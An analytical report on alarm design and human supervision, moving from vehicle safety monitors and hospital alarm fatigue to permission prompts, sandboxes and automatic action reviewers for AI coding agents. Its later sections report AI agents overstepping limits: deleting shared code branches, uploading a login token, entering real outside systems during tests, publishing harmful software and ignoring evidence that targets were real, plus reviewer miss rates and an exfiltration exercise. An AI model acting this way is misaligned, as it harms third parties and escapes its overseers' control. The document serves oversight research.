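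As described in the application, the method counts crossings and near misses but does not score how quickly a supervisor corrects them. Engineers could calculate this correction time from a log of when each crossing began and ended. It would distinguish a supervisor who restores the gap in one second from one who takes ten, but the calculation would have to exclude cases in which the automatic brakes or the other driver restored the gap.

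The main practical difficulty is the size of the middle envelope. If the two cars are again travelling at 30 m/s and the supervisor needs 2.5 s to respond, the gap has to be about 131 m even if the software holds its speed during that time. If the software wrongly accelerates at 3 m/s², one of the malfunctions that Koopman wants the envelope to cover, the gap has to be about 204 m. In normal motorway traffic, other cars would be inside that distance nearly all the time, so the count would measure traffic density more than supervision. A usable version would need less severe assumptions, and the application reports no tests that would show how to choose them.

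The monitor also has to detect the danger. The application allows it to share the car's perception system to save money, or to use a separate one to be more independent. In Tempe, a shared system would probably have given the supervisor little or no earlier warning.

Koopman would accept many false alarms to miss fewer real failures. At first, about half of the outer crossings and a third of the middle ones would be false. False outer crossings only create work for the analysts who read the log. A false middle crossing sounds a buzzer that the supervisor hears in the car, and the application warns that people who hear frequent false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

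## How people respond to false alarms: experiments and hospital counts

Koopman warns about what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, in which people who hear many false alarms respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Laboratory experiments have produced the effect many times. It is less certain how much it affects trained people at work, and a study of air traffic controllers found almost no sign of it.

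### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A driver who brakes at every collision warning is complying, while one who looks away from the road because the warning is silent is relying on it.

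Meyer had argued in earlier work that the two kinds of error do different damage. False alerts make an alert less informative, so they should reduce compliance. Misses make silence less informative, so they should reduce reliance. Just as an alert has a predictive value, silence has a negative predictive value:

negative predictive value = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

If an alarm never misses a danger, this value is 100%, however many false alerts it gives. A smoke detector that goes off when toast burns may still be completely reliable when it is silent.

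### An experiment with two unreliable alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction on 32 students, and the work appeared in a journal the following year. The students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a stated range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the value left the range in half of them.

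One group had no alarm. The others heard a voice alarm that was either perfect or right in 60% of trials. One unreliable alarm's errors were all false alerts, and the other's were all misses. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alerts | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
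| False alerts | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The accuracy score d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the bell curves for safe and dangerous readings, so a higher score is better.

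The results for compliance matched the prediction. Students whose alarm gave false alerts took four times as long to respond to true alerts as students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still wrongly accepted 35% of the false alerts. Misses did not reduce compliance.

As expected, misses reduced reliance on the alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed, but they followed the target less accurately. Unexpectedly, false alerts reduced reliance too. The alarm with false alerts never missed a failure, so those students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their average tracking error before any alert or failure was 243 on the experiment's scale, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none.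 The difference between the two unreliable alarms was not statistically significant.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the double harm. First, the alarm with false alerts sounded 72 times, compared with 40 for the perfect alarm, and each alert pulled attention away from the joystick. Second, people notice a false alert immediately but can overlook a miss, so false alerts may damage trust in the whole system. Third, the students may have glanced at the gauge before an alert sounded so that they could judge it faster.

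The last explanation is more plausible than the researchers allow. They object that these students' decisions were slower, but the decisions might have been even slower without the early glances. An alert came in nine trials out of ten, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so the students had good reason to prepare for one. If that was the cause, false alerts would do much less harm to reliance where alerts are rare.

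The experiment was also small, with eight students in each group before the researchers excluded one for unusually poor tracking. Other experiments have given mixed results on whether the two kinds of error have separate effects.

### How many alarms people answer

Failing to respond to an alarm matters more than responding slowly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

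Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 25% of them, that person ignores three quarters of the real dangers the system detects. Matching also produces fewer correct decisions than ignoring every alarm (62.5% versus 75%).

Someone who wants to keep expected losses low should answer every alarm if

V × (cost of ignoring a real danger) > (1 − V) × (cost of a needless response)

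where V is the predictive value, and otherwise should answer none. In the first section's example, where 9% of alerts were real, crews should therefore obey every alert, since a crash costs far more than ten abandoned landings. A crew that matched would obey about one in eleven.

People respond to alarms more sensibly when they can check whether the alarms are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people, using alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no other information and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, but giving participants another task changed the result.

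This suggests that a warning system should show the evidence for each alert. But the supervisor may not have time to check it. The crew at Mount Salak had only 24 seconds. Manzey and colleagues give an in-flight icing alert as an example of an alarm that a pilot cannot check at all.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

A much-cited estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007) puts the point at which an imperfect aid stops helping at about 70% reliability. Reliability here means the share of all cases, dangerous or safe, in which the aid is right:

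reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases

*Separation Management*, an FAA technical note (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), explains how Wickens and Dixon obtained the figure. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

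Scoring by statistical significance is crude, because a large effect in a small experiment can score 0. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Differences in reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

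Only two of the 12 studies found any case in which people did worse with the aid than without it. The same research group ran both, using similar flying tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without these two studies, the data would contain no crossing point.

A more serious problem for safety systems is that reliability includes the times a system is correctly silent, so when dangers are rare, a disconnected alarm can score higher than a working one. The imaginary warning system in the first section was right on 99.99% of flights, although only 9% of its alerts were real. If someone disconnected it, it would be wrong only on the 100 dangerous flights out of ten million, and its reliability would rise to 99.999%.

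The FAA team ran into this problem when it assessed Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool exceeded the 65% threshold when the team counted all the times it correctly gave no alert, but fell short when the team counted none of them. Using predictive value instead would avoid the problem, but in these studies it had no statistically reliable relationship with whether an aid helped.

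A later experiment found that an alarm helped even slightly below the supposed 70% limit. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) gave 65 students a simulated flight task with either no alarm or one that detected between 68.75% and 93.75% of faults. Every group with an alarm detected faults better than the group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm had to give more attention to monitoring and did worse on another task. The comparison with the 70% limit is loose because the paper defines reliability as the share of faults detected and does not count the times an alarm was correctly silent.

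The threshold is best treated as a reminder that a poor aid can take up more attention than it saves, not as a standard for deciding whether a terrain warning or collision alert is good enough.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in air traffic controllers at work. They examined radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and counted a response if an aircraft changed its path. Of the alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases in which aircraft came too close.

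The predictive value of these alerts was therefore 53%, close to the 56% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The students became much slower, but the controllers apparently did not, so predictive value alone cannot explain the difference.

One likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar and can check an alert almost at once, while the students had to turn away from the joystick and do mental arithmetic. Controllers are also trained professionals who know that a mistake could kill people, whereas the students risked losing part of a bonus.

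The controllers had also often acted before the alert sounded, which is good practice but makes the study a weaker test of the cry-wolf effect. A controller who has already noticed a conflict doesn't need to trust the alarm. Distrust would do the most harm when the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, and the 497 alerts in the sample may include few such cases. The study also compared only five facilities, and a correlation across five points has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

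Distrust of alarms is hard to recognise from response records. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), the FAA study that the NTSB later cited in its Washington report, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. Such records do not distinguish a controller who correctly judges that a conflict will resolve itself from one who has stopped paying attention to alerts.

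The field study is good evidence that skilled people who have other information can tolerate an alarm that is wrong about half the time. It does not show that they could tolerate one that is wrong nine times out of ten, which is closer to the rate in intensive care.

### 2.5 million alarms in a month

Hospital monitors track a patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heart's rhythm appears abnormal. When staff become desensitised to these alarms, hospitals call it alarm fatigue. In 2010, a patient at a US medical center died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

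*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms of six types that signal a dangerous heart rhythm. Where two of them judged the same alarm, they agreed 95% of the time. They found that 88.8% were false:

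| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic rhythm, no effective pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a milder form) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

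One patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the average is less typical than it appears. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the others were false.

Many of the true alarms were nuisance alerts. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, so even the 5% of those alarms that were correct required no action. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. About one in 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms signaled such an emergency.

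The reviewers rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false alarms. A larger problem was that the software did not make full use of its data. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles, known as leads. Of the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for a visible heartbeat, 91% had one in at least one lead. The patient with the most alarms had weak signals in six leads and a clear one in the seventh. Using all seven leads could eliminate many false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive.

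Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They also reviewed only events that set off an alarm, so they could not count dangers the monitors missed.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms is linked to fatigue, or agreed on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure alone caused fatigue, nurses who worked more days should have been more fatigued, but a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

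### Graded alarms

Grading alarms can help people decide which to answer first. The San Francisco monitors beeped three times for a crisis, twice for a warning, once for an advisory and not at all for a message. The hospital graded asystole, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia as crises, and the other three reviewed rhythms as warnings.

These grades rank how serious a condition would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. Combined, the figures in the table show that 82% of the crisis alarms, which sounded as three beeps, were false, compared with 93% of the warnings.

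A designer could instead grade alerts by likelihood. A two-grade system could use both thresholds from the first section's example:

| Grade | Alerts | Real dangers | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, above the higher threshold | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Caution, between the two thresholds | 999 | 9 | 0.9% |

Supervisors could then obey the warnings with confidence. But the cautions become even less believable than a single alarm at the lower threshold, and people who learn to ignore them will miss nine real dangers. The scheme works best if a caution requires only a quick response, such as a glance at a display.

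Experimental support for adding alert levels is weak. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for traffic conflicts, and varied the alert threshold and the number of alert levels. The pilots complied less as false alerts increased, and three levels worked no better than two.

### Do the remedies help patients?

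The simplest remedy is to delay the alarm until a reading has stayed abnormal for some time. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch, which found that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%. Welch worked from recorded data and so could not tell how the longer delay would have affected patients.

The right delay depends on the condition. Requiring ventricular tachycardia to last 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms, and the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology did not think shorter episodes warranted an alarm. Requiring 30 seconds would have removed 93%, but the alarm would have come half a minute into each of the 12 cardiac arrests.

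Staff can also adjust alarm limits to suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the standard limit of 130, but nobody changed the limit. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should detect such patterns and offer the nurse a new limit, since busy people forget to change it.

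More recent work reports fewer alarms or faster responses:

- *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found that response times were 15% to 23% shorter among nurses who used a reminder of good alarm practice. It also cites a 31% fall in the number of alarms after another hospital team introduced a package of measures called CEASE.
- *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), from a neonatal unit in Kenya, estimates that modest changes to blood-oxygen alarms could reduce them to fewer than ten a day even in busy settings.

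The Kenyan study also cites analyses in which adjusted alarm delays did not compromise monitoring before cardiac arrests and urgent transfers. This is some reassurance that monitors that sound fewer alarms can still detect emergencies, but it is not evidence that patients do better.

Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found that benefits varied, that combined packages had not proved better than single measures, and that there was little direct evidence about patient monitoring or lasting improvement. Study designs are often weak. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) covers nine publications, mostly quality-improvement projects, surveys, interviews and comparisons without random assignment. Such designs cannot easily separate the effects of new alarm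 limits, training and management attention when a unit introduces them together.

Researchers usually count alarms instead of deaths, partly because a trial measuring deaths would have to be very large. In San Francisco, 7.6% of the patients died in hospital. A trial would need about 10,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6.6%, and the five units together would take nearly four years to treat that many. Counting alarms gives a clear result within weeks.

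Some hospitals hope that artificial intelligence will produce better alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of the research, calls this promising, mainly because clinicians already use AI to support other decisions and the authors expect further advances. Human reviewers recognised many false alarms by combining all seven heart leads with blood pressure and oxygen readings, and a learned model could do the same. But because emergencies are rare, even a model that scored well in tests could give mostly false alarms.

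## AI agents on computers: approval prompts and automatic checks

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programmers often let agents work with their own files and accounts. A user who must approve every step is in much the same position as a nurse among hospital monitors, because nearly all the approval requests are harmless but a few are not.

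A car's stopping distance follows from its speed and brakes, but the safety envelope for software depends on context. A command that deletes old files may be harmless in one folder and ruinous in another. The most important factor is whether somebody can undo the result. A programmer can reverse a bad edit if the computer keeps earlier versions, but nobody can take back a password that strangers have copied. When an action can't be undone, the last chance to prevent harm is just before it runs.

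Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes separate incidents from the AI company's log in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user intended.

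### Limiting what an agent can reach

Developers have to write the boundary themselves, and they can combine several kinds of limit:

- The agent may change files in one project folder but not elsewhere.
- It may connect only to listed network addresses.
- It has only the tools its task needs, such as one that reads a database but cannot alter it.
- It can spend only a fixed amount, which caps the possible loss.
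- It needs a person's approval for certain actions, such as updating a public website.
- The software refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

Limits on folders, networks, tools and spending work even when nobody is watching, while an approval depends on the judgement of the person giving it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both approaches. The company built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent. This is a closed-off environment in which the operating system enforces the limits. The agent can change files in its working folder, but network access is off by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little damage.

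Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The code can reach only two of the user's folders, the one the user has chosen and a settings folder. Anthropic reasons that people who don't write code shouldn't have to judge whether a command is safe.

Fixed limits can also stop actions that look authorised. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. A reviewer checking whether the user had requested this would have found that they had, but blocking the connection would still have stopped it.

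The limits can have gaps. Cowork's list of permitted addresses had to include Anthropic's service, and an outside report showed that files could be sent through it to someone else's account. Anthropic then restricted that connection to the user's own session.

### From proposed action to execution

Anthropic's documentation sets out a fixed order of checks in Claude Code. When the agent proposes an action:

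1. The program compares it with the user's rules. Rules that deny an action come first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it. The first match decides, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad refusal.
2. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. Most other actions need a decision. In manual mode, the user sees the proposed command and can approve it once, approve similar commands from then on, or refuse. In auto mode, now the starting mode for most interactive sessions, a second AI model reviews the action instead.
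4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends permission rules that are too broad, such as one that lets the agent run any program, because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

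If the reviewing server returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action, because delaying a command usually only wastes time. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not intervene when its data are unreliable.

The program enforces the rules, not the model that runs the agent. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send code to the shared repository). The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, but the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, while a written deny rule stays in place. Because a deny rule matches only the usual wording of a command, Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent writes the command.

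### Approvals and interruptions

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering accounts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

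Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for when the agent goes wrong. The interruption figures only partly support this. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons concern danger. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

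### Why the approval rate cannot show who is reading

Suppose a user receives 1,000 prompts, and 30 of them are for actions the user would not want. A careful reader refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Somebody who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but refuses only about one of the unwanted actions. If only one action in 1,000 were unwanted, the careful reader would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users are therefore willing to refuse, but a plan contains many decisions they might want to change, while most prompts concern routine commands. Finding out whether people read the prompts requires measuring how they respond to dangerous ones.

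Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The same commands went to the automatic reviewer:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
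| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer caught 89%. Adding the testers to the reviewer would have helped very little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer let through. They would have caught about 16 of those if their catches had been independent of the reviewer's.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline resembles alarm fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why they missed five out of six at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared because their own projects weren't at risk. Programmers whose work is at risk might do better. The study shows that people can approve obvious dangers at a very high rate, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

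### How automatic reviewers work

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, makes a yes-or-no decision about each action. Only if it flags the action does the model reason through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
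| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more dangers, the same trade-off as raising a warning threshold. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. This also leaves the reviewer with less information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

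In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

This weakness mattered much more in a test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that they gave the agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and varied how specific the instructions were. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). The tasks made authorisation unusually hard to judge, so these rates don't represent ordinary use, but they show how much a reviewer's score depends on the test set.

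*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks, and found that the reviewers do better when the scope of the user's permission is explicit. Codex's reviewer reads shortened results of earlier commands and can look things up, while the other two rely on the user's messages and the proposed actions.

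### What the error rates mean for a day's work

If an agent sends 400 actions a day to the reviewer, the reviewer would wrongly block between one and two of them at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured. The fast filter alone would wrongly block 34.

The number of misses depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which no published figure settles. The table uses two invented rates over 250 working days, or 100,000 actions, together with the 17% miss rate:

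| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangers stopped | Dangers missed | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

At the higher rate, one dangerous action gets through about every three weeks, although not all of them would cause lasting damage. Across the 9% to 30% range for the miss rate, between 9 and 30 would get through each year.

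Most blocks in both rows are false alarms, but this matters less than it would for a pilot or a nurse. The agent receives the block and usually finds another way to continue. The user isn't alerted, so false alarms don't reduce their trust in the warnings.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a replacement for user approval when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. That is higher than the human approval rate for Claude Code, but neither rate shows how carefully the actions were checked. If the reviewer handles too many routine actions, OpenAI's documentation advises users to fix the sandbox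 boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

### An envelope that nobody enforced

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests came from an outside partner, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in a fuller account in September.

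Only a sentence in the instructions set the boundary in these tests. A working network block would have held regardless of what the models did, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. The runs continued for 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic's first search of the records missed it, and the company did not identify it until August.

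The models' behaviour was also at fault, along with the open connection. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, since the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were discounting evidence that it was real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the outside systems look more real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from that point.

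Anthropic also checked whether the auto-mode reviewer, which was not running in these tests, would have stopped the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent harm. For an internal research model, it would have blocked only 7%. Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked like a normal security exercise, which the reviewer's instructions allowed. If so, the reviewer and the agent made the same false assumption. A car's safety monitor can similarly miss an obstacle if it uses the same sensors as the main software.

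A different monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto-mode reviewer.

Simply testing the connection before each run could have exposed the error. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Such a check would not have helped in a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. When a task needs a connection, the boundary has to specify which systems the agent may access.

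### Should agents ask less often?

The strongest reason to remove prompts is that users already avoid them. A quarter of sessions start with checks switched off, and for those sessions a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is far safer than no check. Constant approval is also impractical when an agent works for hours or several agents work in parallel. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

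Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and the figures don't include how often each kind of session was flagged. If the system flagged more harmless auto-mode sessions, that alone would lower the auto-mode percentage.

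Longer runs could offset some of the safety gain. In the tester study, people let through 86% of dangerous commands, while the reviewer let through 11%. If users gave agents enough extra work that they attempted eight times as many dangerous actions, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic's ninefold figure measures time between interruptions, not the number of actions, so it does not show that this has happened.

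Removing prompts also removes a chance for users to supply information that only they have, such as who owns a file or what "clean up" was supposed to include. Interrupting the agent later does not help if the action cannot be undone. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic sells the product and supplied most of the favourable evidence, although outside companies ran some of the tests.

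A compromise is to keep prompts only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions a day would ask for approval about three times. Claude Code users can already set rules that force a prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode. Three prompts a day would leave users time to read each one, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Each prompt would therefore also have to show clearly what the user could lose.
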